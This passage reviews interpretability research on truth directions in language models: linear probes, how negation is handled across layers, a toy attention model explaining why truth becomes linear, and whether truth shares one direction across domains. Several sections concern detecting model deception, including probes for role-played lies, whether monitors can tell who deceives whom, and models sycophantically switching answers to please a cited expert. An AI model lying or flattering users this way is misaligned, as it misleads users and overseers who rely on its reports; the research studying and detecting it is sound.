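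The two slots also appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Neither speaker had a permanent slot, because the slots depended on whose description was current. In one version, the assistant's turn described the assistant, with lines such as "I wake at dawn without alarms", and the user's next turn described the user. The model encoded these traits much as it did those of invented characters. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that separate slots might let a model represent the user's beliefs alongside its own when it deceives someone, but they did not test this.

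Deception is a further complication because it involves two parties. A model intending to trick its user involves the same concepts as a user intending to trick the model, but with the roles reversed. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied such reversals in three open models, using pairs like doctor and nurse rather than sentences about deception. At the last token of a sentence, a linear probe identified who did what to whom with about 98% accuracy for pairs it had trained on. For a new pair, its accuracy was 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper attributes this below-chance accuracy to the design of the probing test, but the result gives no sign of a general direction for "the one who did it" at that token. Probes on the person's own token did transfer to new pairs, though with only 59–64% accuracy.

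Other researchers had proposed monitoring a small part of the residual stream associated with words the model might produce. Probes there identified the roles with only 57–59% accuracy, no better than in a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads only this part could detect "model", "user" and "deceive" without identifying who is deceiving whom.

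## How the truth direction forms from layer to layer

To represent "The city of Paris is in France" as true, a model has to match Paris with France. For "The city of Paris is not in France", it also has to combine the result with "not". The model seems to do the matching first and the combining several layers later. A probe at an early layer can therefore separate true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly and still get nearly every negated statement wrong.

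### The first evidence

Marks and Tegmark sampled the countries in their false statements about cities in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so "China" at the end of a statement did not indicate whether it was true. In compound statements ("It is the case both that ... and that ..."), each half was independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 71%, so the whole statement was true half the time.

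"The Geometry of Truth" examined the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's activations at the final full stop of each statement, in layer 15 of 40, a location chosen using a patching experiment. The model read each statement by itself, without being asked to judge it. True and false statements formed separate clusters along the two axes on which the activations varied most, which were found without using labels. Truth was therefore one of the largest differences among statements built from the same template. The clusters emerged quickly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later for compound statements.

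The truth direction sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true comparisons from false ones, but the truth directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposite. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of comparison shared a truth direction.

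The axes for statements about cities and for their negations changed in a similar way across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. They started out opposite, were roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and lined up later. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers encode something like close association, such as that between Paris and France. A statement linking two closely associated things tends to be true if it is affirmative and false if it is negated. Later layers would then give more weight to a feature that tracks truth in both kinds of statement.

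Adding negated statements about cities to the training data also made the direction better for steering. The difference of means then moved the model's answers about false translations 85% of the way to its usual answers for true ones, up from 77%. But a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text, with no factual statements, still moved the answers 70% of the way, even though it was a poor truth probe. This may be because truth and probability nearly coincide in the translation statements. The 85% result is therefore weaker evidence for a direction specific to truth than it first appears.

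### A direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They used six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, and wrote every statement in an affirmative and a negated form. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximated each activation as

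h ≈ μ + t·G + t·p·P

where μ is the average activation for that set of statements, and G and P are two vectors chosen to make the squared errors as small as possible. G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. P agrees with G on affirmative statements but runs the opposite way on negated ones.

They fitted both vectors at layer 12 of the chat version of LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers, and tested them on a topic left out of the fitting. G classified both affirmative and negated statements well. P classified affirmative statements well but had close to 0% accuracy on negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two vectors, so it learns a mixture of them. The same structure appeared in three other models, including the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

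After everything unrelated to truth was averaged out, two dimensions explained over 60% of the remaining variance, and adding statements with "and" or "or" did not produce a third large one. These two directions don't capture everything about truth, since a new probe could still separate true city statements from false ones after both were removed, probably by using features specific to that topic. True and false number comparisons separated along G but not along P, as though they had no polarity.

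Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from G and a separate direction for polarity. On new topics it was about as accurate as logistic regression (94%). On statements with "and" or "or", which neither classifier had seen in training, it was 75% accurate and logistic regression was 70% accurate. The gap was larger on role-played conversations, such as one in which an estate agent is asked about termites. There it separated 49 clear lies from 55 truthful replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The lies were also false statements, so this test can't show whether the classifier detects dishonesty or only falsehood.

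### A worked example

Two perpendicular unit vectors, g and q, are enough to show how the mixture fails. Suppose a statement's activation, leaving out the average and any noise, is

h = t·a·g + t·p·b·q

where a is the strength of the general truth signal and b the strength of the one that flips. For affirmative statements p = 1, so true ones lie at a·g + b·q and false ones at the opposite point. A difference-of-means probe trained on them learns the direction a·g + b·q. Its score for any statement is

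score = t·(a² + p·b²)

If a = 0.5 and b = 1, a true affirmative statement scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, but a true negated one scores 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The probe therefore labels every true negated statement false and every false one true. If a = 1 and b = 0.3, the scores are 1.09 and 0.91, and the same training procedure gives a probe that works on both kinds of statement. Whether the probe works on both depends on whether a is larger than b.

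| | a = 0.5, b = 1 | a = b = 0.7 | a = 1, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a true affirmative statement | 1.25 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Score of a true negated statement | −0.75 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions | −0.6 | 0 | 0.83 |

The last row gives the cosine between the direction from false to true among affirmative statements, a·g + b·q, and the corresponding direction among negated statements, a·g − b·q. A cosine of −1 means the directions are opposite, 0 means they are perpendicular, and 1 means they are the same. As a grows relative to b, the two directions go from nearly opposite to perpendicular to nearly aligned. Marks and Tegmark saw this sequence across the layers of LLaMA-2, and a gradual change in the strengths a and b is enough to produce it.

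The signal along q follows the product t·p, which is +1 for "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated), and −1 for "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". So q encodes whether the city and the country belong together, which is the close association that Marks and Tegmark proposed. Papers call q a polarity-sensitive truth direction, although its signal is the same with or without the "not".

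### One statement through 32 layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained logistic probes at every layer. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained each probe on the activations at the final full stop of statements like "The city of Paris is in France." and scored it by AUROC.

From layer 4, the probe separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly. By then, the full stop carries information about whether Paris and France belong together. When Poulis and colleagues applied the same probe to negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. It then rose, and in the middle layers the probe worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

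They also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of the two directions explained. At layer 7, the direction that flips explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the other, whose share was falling.

These shares fit the worked example. If they are proportional to b² and a², the cosine at layer 7 would be (0.10 − 0.38)/(0.10 + 0.38) = −0.58, almost the same as the value in the first column of the table. Layer 12 corresponds to the middle column, where a probe trained on affirmative statements should do no better than guessing on negated ones. The example leaves out noise and the rest of the truth-related variance (about half the total at layer 7), so the close match is partly luck.

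Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes mainly capture polarity and that the model has not yet computed truth. Both conclusions seem slightly too strong. The early probe separates matching pairs from mismatched ones, not affirmative statements from negated ones as a direction for polarity alone would. If a tenth of the variance at layer 7 lies along the general direction, some of the combining may have happened by then. A probe trained on both polarities could use that signal even if a stronger one masked it for a probe trained only on affirmative statements.

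Their criticism of single-layer studies is better supported. Bürger and colleagues found two directions of similar importance at layer 12, which is in the middle of a transition. A few layers earlier or later, one direction would have dominated. The two-dimensional structure is real at that layer, but it is a temporary stage in how the model represents truth.

The variance ratio that Bürger and colleagues used to choose layer 12 is not suited to detecting this. Within a dataset of one polarity, the squared distance between true and false statements is proportional to a² + b², regardless of which term is larger. In the worked example, the separation is larger in the first column than in the last (1.25 against 1.09), so with equal noise the rule would select the layer where the probe fails on negations. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used the same rule on Llama-3.1-8B but grouped affirmative,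 negated and compound statements by topic, which should count the flipping signal as noise. It also selected layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks in their own set.

Other studies also place the best layer for simple facts near the middle. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it tested. Small neural networks did worse than linear probes in that study, so the comparison gives no evidence of a truth signal that only a nonlinear probe can find. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements together. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 14 on simple templates and at layer 16, halfway through the model, on a harder collection that included "and" and "or" statements. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B,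 the accuracy of Bürger and colleagues' classifier on the harder collection levelled off from layer 21, again halfway through, while plain logistic regression was erratic. Layer 12 may have been too early for compound statements, which could partly explain why Bürger and colleagues reported only 75% accuracy on them.

After the middle of the network, the truth direction changes less from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues compared probes from all pairs of layers and found that early-layer probes pointed in different directions, while late-layer probes were similar, as one would expect if the signal persists in the residual stream.

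### Statements the model has to work out

Recalling where Paris is takes one step. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require several steps and draw on the same knowledge of cities or on simple arithmetic. The answers in the false equations were off by 1 to 10, so they were never obviously wrong.

| Example | What checking it requires | Where truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France." | One fact | Layer 4 |
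| "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | One fact and a negation | Early to middle layers |
| A statement that Paris is in France and Dortmund in Germany | Two facts | Early to middle layers |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Two facts | Early to middle layers |
| "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | Five facts and a count | Late layers |
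| "37 + 15 = 52." | One calculation | Late layers |
| "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | Three calculations | Late layers |

For single calculations, AUROC was still only about 0.65 at layer 12, whereas for simple facts it had become nearly perfect well before that layer. One would expect this if the model has to compute 37 + 15 before it can compare the result with 52.

A model can solve the two-city list without counting, by checking whether both cities are in France. With three cities this shortcut no longer works, and the best AUROC fell from nearly 1 to about 0.8. It changed little with four or five cities, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

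Probes trained on one task often failed on a harder version. At layer 25, a probe trained on two-city lists scored 0.57 on five-city lists, barely above guessing, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82. In arithmetic, even a probe trained on two calculations stayed below 0.65 on three. The late layers also converged less clearly on a single direction for counting and arithmetic. Noise may contribute, because probes that separate their classes poorly have less reliable weights and will look dissimilar even if the underlying direction is the same.

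The truth direction may fail on statements that require reasoning because the model never worked out whether they were true. An eight-billion-parameter model may be unable to evaluate three nested calculations without writing out the steps, and no probe can recover a result that the model never computed. Poulis and colleagues did not analyze the models' answers, so their results don't rule this out. The gap between 0.57 and 0.82 is better evidence that the direction itself is limited, because there the activations did contain information that the simpler task's direction missed. A wording-only baseline would still be needed to show how much of the 0.82 comes from the text alone.

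A probe can work with a direction that accounts for only a small share of the variance if the rest of the variation lies along other directions. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance in simple city statements and about 1% in five-city lists. It also accounted for only 1% in single calculations, where true and false statements still separated.

Poulis and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all from the Llama and Gemma families, so larger models and reasoning models may behave differently. They took activations only from the last token, but a model could store truth elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. Harder statements were also longer, so it is hard to separate the effects of difficulty and length. Still, the drop in transfer from simple facts to counting appeared in all four models.

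### Asking the model to judge

Poulis and colleagues first gave the model statements alone, then repeated their experiments with the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. Probes trained with and without this prompt pointed in quite different directions, and for simple facts, negations and "and" statements they became almost perpendicular. But probes trained with differently worded questions were very similar.

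A set of control prompts helps to find the cause:

- Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop changed little, so the shift is not due to the punctuation mark.
- Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave directions much like those with no prompt at all.
- Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence." or the meaningless "Green table running bright." while keeping "Answer:" also moved the directions, though less than a real question did.

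The largest shift therefore requires both a question and a cue to answer it, probably because the last token then encodes the answer the model is about to give, as in Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment. A probe at "Answer:" may find a direction for the upcoming "yes" or "no", while a probe at the statement's full stop can only detect what the model computes while reading.

This would also explain why probes transferred better when the prompt included a general question. Without a prompt, a probe trained on single calculations at layer 25 averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of simple factual statement, and one trained on two calculations transferred only weakly. With any of the three general questions, the averages rose to 1.0 and 0.96, respectively. The control prompts did not produce this improvement. If arithmetic and geography lead to the same kind of answer, a direction for that answer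 should transfer between them even if the model represents their truth differently beforehand. Poulis and colleagues interpret the gain more cautiously, as a partial alignment of truth directions, and their results are consistent with both interpretations.

The benefit was also uneven. In the Gemma models, it appeared mainly for probes trained on counting and tested on simple facts. No prompt made probes transfer well to the harder counting tasks in any model. In practice, a probe trained on bare statements may fail when the same statements appear after a question. At some layers, the accuracy of probes for simple facts and negations dropped sharply.

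### Where the signal is assembled

A signal can persist many layers after the model computes it, so Palit and colleagues trace a probe's score back to its sources. They replace each MLP block with an approximation made of many features, only a few of which are active at once, then calculate how much each feature contributes to the score.

In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the truth probe was 88% accurate at layer 14, where its score rose most steeply. The features that best predicted the score were mostly in the middle layers, with several at layer 9. Each of these was active in only 14 to 21 of 100 statements, but shifted the score sharply in those statements.

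For toxicity, by contrast, two features in the first layer, which respond to slurs and swear words, explained much of the probe's score. Each was active in about half of the texts, and the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points when either was active. The list of active features alone was enough to predict toxicity scores well at every layer, with a rank correlation of at least 0.66. For truth, the correlation peaked at 0.66 at layer 12 and declined after layer 15. This difference makes sense because a single word can make a text toxic but can't make a sentence like "The city of Paris is in France." true.

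It is less clear what the middle-layer features compute. Palit and colleagues describe one at layer 9 as a falsehood detector, but it fires on place names, which occur in true statements too. The feature may help retrieve a city's location, or it may only mark the statement as being about geography. The probe was trained on cities, translations and other facts, apparently all in affirmative form, so its direction could mix general truth with close association, as in the worked example. The result also comes from only one model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the truth probe was only 55% accurate at the layer chosen for tracing, so there was almost no truth signal to trace.

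*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested how models combine a fact with "not". It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Two of the base models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, judged negated statements badly, and Apertus tended to get them backwards. Probes trained on negated statements classified them perfectly, but probes trained on plain statements ranked false negated statements as truer than true ones, even two thirds of the way through the network. After fine-tuning, the models' answers were much better, and the probes trained on plain statements ranked negated statements correctly.

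To find which layers were responsible for the improvement, Laubrock built hybrids from the lower layers of one version and the upper layers of the other. A hybrid with the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one still judged negations well, but the improvement disappeared when the first 16 layers came from the base model. The change therefore depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, roughly where the general truth direction overtakes the other direction in Llama-3.1-8B.

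Patching showed that fine-tuning had changed the two models in different places. In OLMo 2, copying only the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations on the statement's tokens into the base model produced 82% of the improvement, even though the base model's later layers were unchanged. Fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could already use the new encoding. In Apertus, patching the statement's tokens never produced more than 23% of the improvement, while patching the tokens between the statement and the answer produced 96% at layer 10.

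These probes used activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for a judgment, so they may have partly detected the upcoming answer. This matters least for OLMo 2, where the patched tokens were part of the statement. The same pattern held there when the statement came before the question, so the model could not yet have been preparing an answer as it read the statement. However, the base versions of Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B did not need the correction. They already judged the negated statements perfectly, so predicting text alone can be enough for a model to learn to apply the "not".

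## Why training produces a truth direction

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether a truth direction comes from training or from the probe. Four kinds of probe at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false statements about animals with an AUROC of 1.0. When random weights replaced the trained ones, the probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58. Training therefore creates the signal, even though next-word prediction doesn't label sentences as true or false. The signal must either help the model predict text or be a side effect of something that does.

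### How truth helps to predict the next claim

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore give "flat" a higher probability.

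One test for such clustering used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked which events certainly happened and which certainly did not. Only 2.1% of events were marked as certainly not having happened, but both events in a pair from the same article had this label about twice as often as chance would predict (0.090% of pairs against 0.044%). This is weak support for the hypothesis, because an accurate article can also mention an event that didn't happen, such as a strike that was averted.

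An earlier version of the idea relies on who is speaking. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) hypothesizes that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, and that models learn to recognize these sources as a group. A probe on the chat model Alpaca predicted from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. Training Alpaca further on truthful answers raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Style or leading questions could explain some of these results, so Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial dataset without such cues.

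### One attention layer, step by step

Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Peru Lima". There are 20 subjects, each with one correct attribute. With probability ρ = 0.8, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the 20 attributes.

A model that knows the facts but ignores the first pair should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 81%. If it checks the first pair, it can do better. After a correct first pair the figure should be 99%, and after a wrong one only 5%. With a very large number of attributes, the average saving in prediction loss is

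H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 0.72 bits per example at ρ = 0.8 and zero if every sequence is true.

The toy model has one attention head and no MLP block. Every token has one dimension of the residual stream for its role as input and another for its role as a possible output, and three more dimensions mark the position. Attention is a plain average over the current token and all earlier ones. Training changes only the value matrix W, which determines what each token contributes to that average. After training, W has roughly this form:

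W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

Here e is a token's input vector, u is its output vector, g(x) is the correct attribute of subject x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that has attribute y. The token "France" raises the score of "Paris" and subtracts the input vector of "France". The token "Paris" lowers the score of "Paris" and adds the input vector of "France".

When "Peru" attends to "France Paris", the two contributions cancel if the four strengths are equal. When it attends to "France Tokyo", four terms remain:

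−α e(France) + α e(Japan) + β u(Paris) − β u(Tokyo)

To see what happens next, set all the strengths to 3 and leave out what the position markers contribute through W. The average over three tokens divides each contribution by 3, and "Peru" cancels its own input vector. With p as the marker for the third position, the residual stream at "Peru" is

- **after "France Paris":** p + u(Lima)
- **after "France Tokyo":** p + u(Lima) + u(Paris) − u(Tokyo) − e(France) + e(Japan)

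The first vector has length √2 and the second √6. Layer normalization divides each vector by its length, so p now has a coefficient of 0.71 after the true pair and 0.41 after the false one. Projecting onto p therefore separates true from false, even though p itself is the same in every sequence, true or false.

Without normalization, no direction could separate true pairs from false ones. The true pairs "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" contain the same four tokens as the false pairs "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". Because the tokens' contributions add up, the two true activations have the same sum as the two false ones, so no linear score can be high for both true pairs and low for both false ones.

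The same division changes the model's confidence. The toy model multiplies its scores by √83, about 9.1, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. "Lima" then gets about 94% after the true pair and 35% after the false one, tied with "Paris". The model is less confident after the false pair, but 35% is still above the ideal 5%. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this tie occurs after every false pair when W has the form above, and their trained model also gave flatter predictions after false pairs.

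### Facts first, truth later

Training first links each subject to its attribute. Normalization then favors removing everything else, because any other component lengthens the vector, and rescaling it lowers the right answer's score. The first pair also interferes with predicting the second attribute, so the model learns to use the first attribute to cancel what its subject added. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three suitably chosen training steps produce this structure in a simplified version of the model without position markers.

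The cancellation removes the terms for a true pair but leaves a residue for a false pair, whose attribute cancels the wrong terms. None of these steps needs a false sequence, so a truth direction can arise from true sequences alone, as it did when the researchers trained the toy model with ρ = 1.

This result depends on fixed attention. When the attention weights were also trained, using only true sequences, the model learned to attend only to the current token, which is a simpler way to avoid the distraction, and no truth signal formed. With a few false sequences (ρ = 0.999), the signal still appeared, but later. Some false sequences therefore seem necessary when attention is trained, which favours the co-occurrence explanation over the side-effect explanation. The theory does not explain why so few are enough.

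The two phases were clearest in a model with 512 subjects, trainable embeddings and attention, and ρ = 0.99. It memorized the facts within 1,000 training batches and then gave the memorized attribute almost full probability, even after a false pair. A linear truth signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs.

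Small transformers with MLP blocks followed the same pattern when trained on sentences about real facts. Each model's training data covered only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't explain why truth about cities and truth about chemical elements should share a direction.

### Evidence from pretrained models

In Llama-3-8B, Ravfogel and colleagues placed true or false sentences about the languages people speak before another sentence on the same topic. In one comparison, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. They then took the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements and added three times that difference to all activations at layer 11, where their probe worked best. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis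 that clustering in the training data created the direction, but neither proves it.

Researchers tested saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to see how the signal develops during training. Each test had four statements, and they compared the model's predictions for the last one after true context and after false context. The entropy gap is how much more uncertain the model was after false context.

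| Training step | Correct completions | Entropy gap | AUROC of truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The phases overlap here. The truth signal grew while the model was still learning facts, perhaps because training kept introducing new ones. But the entropy gap kept widening after learning slowed, which is consistent with the toy model.

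In Pythia, the researchers found no evidence that layer normalization makes truth linearly readable, as it does in the toy model. Instead, the signal grew gradually over many layers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) offers some support for the role of attention. Across 14 small models, attention contributed more to the truth direction than the MLP blocks did at the layer where truth was most readable. One layer later, the MLP contribution opposed the truth direction. These results are compatible with attention making a comparison, but they don't show that the cancellation in the toy model also happens in these models.

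The toy model also defines truth narrowly, as the attribute that usually follows a subject, and its false attributes are random. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested what happens when errors are systematic. The training data included each mathematics problem once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the probability shared between it and all possible wrong ones, where 50% means no preference. With a consistent false rule, the figure was 49%. One other false rule left a mild preference for the correct solution, so consistency alone does not explain the result. These experiments measured predictions rather than directions, but they suggest that a model could fail to distinguish a widespread, consistent falsehood from the truth.

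The toy model also omits negation. Its signal indicates whether a subject and an attribute belong together, which is what the early layers seem to encode before they account for "not".

### Why gender should be linear too

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a more general argument that covers many concepts. They treat each concept as a variable with two values. A context fixes some of these variables and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, and the next word, "king" or "queen", then fixes gender.

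Suppose the odds of the female word against the male one are the same for every pair, in every context that leaves gender open. Then

λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(x)·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

As in Park and colleagues' formula, λ(x) is the final vector for context x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of word y. Both sides are therefore the logarithm of the same odds, and the two difference vectors can differ only along directions in which no such context vector has a component. The condition for this log-odds argument holds if gender is independent of every other concept, which is unrealistic for words like "nurse". For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the differences lie in a subspace with few dimensions.

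The second argument doesn't require equal odds. If the context states that the person is a woman, the male word should have a probability close to zero. To push it there, training must keep increasing the product of λ(x) and the difference between the two words' vectors. Many directions for this difference would work, but gradient descent, the standard training procedure, gradually settles on the one that separates female from male contexts by the widest margin. Every word pair is trained on the same contexts, so all the differences end up parallel. When the context vectors are trained as well, the shift from a male to a female context aligns with these differences. The proof covers only a simplified part of training, in which each context states only one concept.

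For gender, the argument predicts that the directions from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel, as Park and colleagues found. It also predicts that changing a context from male to female moves the final vector in the same direction, so that one vector can be used both to read gender and to steer it, without a special rule for measuring angles. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the word and context directions was 0.97 to 0.99. Jiang and colleagues also tested the prediction in LLaMA-2-7B, mainly with translated sentences, because sentences that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find. The shift from French to Spanish matched the corresponding word direction better than unrelated ones, but the match was much weaker than in the simulations.

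This argument concerns the gender of the next word, so it explains the late-layer directions that predict a model's answer better than it explains a signal that stays on "she" or on the name of a disease.

### What the arguments leave open about depth and honesty

Jiang and colleagues' theorems concern only the vector just before the output, and their simulations have no layers, since each context has its own trainable vector. Lee and colleagues note that the examples of nonlinear structure they survey come most often from the last layer, where the theory applies. The toy model of truth provides a little more information about depth. In four of five runs with three layers, the truth signal formed at the first attribute, and the second layer copied it to the next subject. But neither argument explains why a 32-layer model encodes simple facts in early layers and arithmetic in late ones.

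Jiang and colleagues also assume that the next word reveals the value of every concept. "Queen" reveals gender, but the word after a lie need not reveal that it was a lie. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop this assumption and allow hidden concepts such as a speaker's intent. Under their conditions, the final vector is approximately

λ(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b

where ℓ(x) lists the log probability of each combination of concepts given the context, and A and b are fixed. This is the closest of these results to a theory of an honesty direction. However, the approximation requires the context and the next word together to leave almost no doubt about the concepts, and a successful lie may leave plenty.

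In the co-occurrence explanation, the toy model learns whether a source is reliable, not what the speaker believes. Someone who sincerely repeats errors and someone who knowingly lies could produce the same sequences, so training on those sequences gives a model no basis for encoding the two speakers differently. To learn a direction that tracks honesty, a model would also need training text with clues to what speakers believe, such as a private admission that contradicts a public claim.

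## One truth direction or many

Researchers have not settled whether language models represent truth about cities, biology and arithmetic along the same direction. Some have trained a single probe that works on kinds of task absent from its training data. Others have trained one probe per task and found that the probes point in very different directions and fail on one another's data. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies did not all measure the same property.

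### The strongest results on each side

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first showed that a probe trained on one dataset can fail on others. They trained a logistic probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using the seven-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing is about 50% accurate.

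The researchers then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They tested the probes on eight datasets from three other kinds: short questions answered from memory, summaries and sentence completions. A difference-of-means probe now reached 70% accuracy, compared with 65% for asking the model whether each answer was correct. In Mistral-7B, the probe reached 77%, while the best alternative, a threshold on the answer's probability, reached 64%. Accuracy generally rose as they added more kinds of task, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

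This is good evidence of a shared signal, though not quite of a shared direction in the residual stream. The probe's input combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers into one vector, and probes on the residual stream scored at least three points lower. Scores also varied widely around the average, from 59% on one set of general-knowledge questions to 83% on science questions. GPT models wrote many of the false answers, so a wording-only baseline would help show how much of the transfer comes from the style of those answers.

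Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, make the strongest case for many directions. They had models answer questions from seven datasets on general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. For each dataset, they trained a logistic probe to predict the mark from the activation at the token that ends the answer. The main experiments used the last layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, but two other models and a layer at 75% depth gave similar results.

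Probes trained on one set of general-knowledge questions also worked on other such sets, while those trained on biology or mathematics questions mostly worked only on their own kind of question. The cosine similarity between two probes was above 0.7 for the most similar pair of datasets and below 0.5 for most other pairs. When the researchers limited each probe to a few components of the activation, most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of them.

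Azizian and colleagues also tried to build a probe for each task from the other six. They trained one probe on all six together, looked for the best weighted sum of the six separate probes, and trained a set of small neural networks with a gate that chose among them. All three did worse than a probe trained on the task itself. This would limit their use in practice. On unseen tasks, one method of setting the threshold let through well under the 30% limit of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

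"Orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random vectors with 3,584 components, the number in this model, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would clearly indicate something in common. The comparison with task-specific probes is also demanding, because such a probe can use cues peculiar to its task as well as any shared signal. A common probe can perform worse than a task-specific one and still transfer to some extent.

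### Five kinds of truth

The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which researchers proposed in February 2026, tries to reconcile the two sides. It holds that some directions separate true from false in nearly every domain, some in only one, and others in several. Its main test used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, and five kinds of truth:

- **Definitional:** "A triangle is a polygon with three sides and three angles."
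- **Empirical:** "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes."
- **Logical:** if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c.
- **Fictional:** "Peter Pan can fly."
- **Ethical:** a description of an action, followed by the verdict that it is or is not wrong.

A language model wrote the claims for all but the ethical set. It made false versions in several ways, such as adding "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong name, so that no single type of change would identify the false claims. The researchers presented each claim as an assistant's reply, averaged the activations over its tokens and trained a logistic probe on each kind of claim. The probes transferred well among the five kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical claims.

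Probes trained on the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying little better than chance. To collect examples, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with an introduction from an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who favored a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases, which the researchers counted as lies. In the honest comparison, the same expert favored the answer the model had originally given.

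Calling the switch a lie assumes that the model still believes its first answer. It may instead have deferred to someone who seemed better informed, and then a probe would have no lie to find. The model switched less often when it was more confident, which fits deference too. The researchers kept only cases where the model was fairly confident in its first answer, and got similar results when they instead kept cases where that answer was right. Selecting cases in these ways makes sincere deference less likely but does not rule it out.

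The probes also failed when the user expected falsehoods. In that situation, a statement can be false without being dishonest, so a probe for literal truth should fail if the labels mark honesty.

When the researchers trained one linear probe on all the domains together, it performed almost as well as the best specialized probe in each domain, including the two kinds of lying. So one direction could work for every domain, even though training on a single domain had never produced it.

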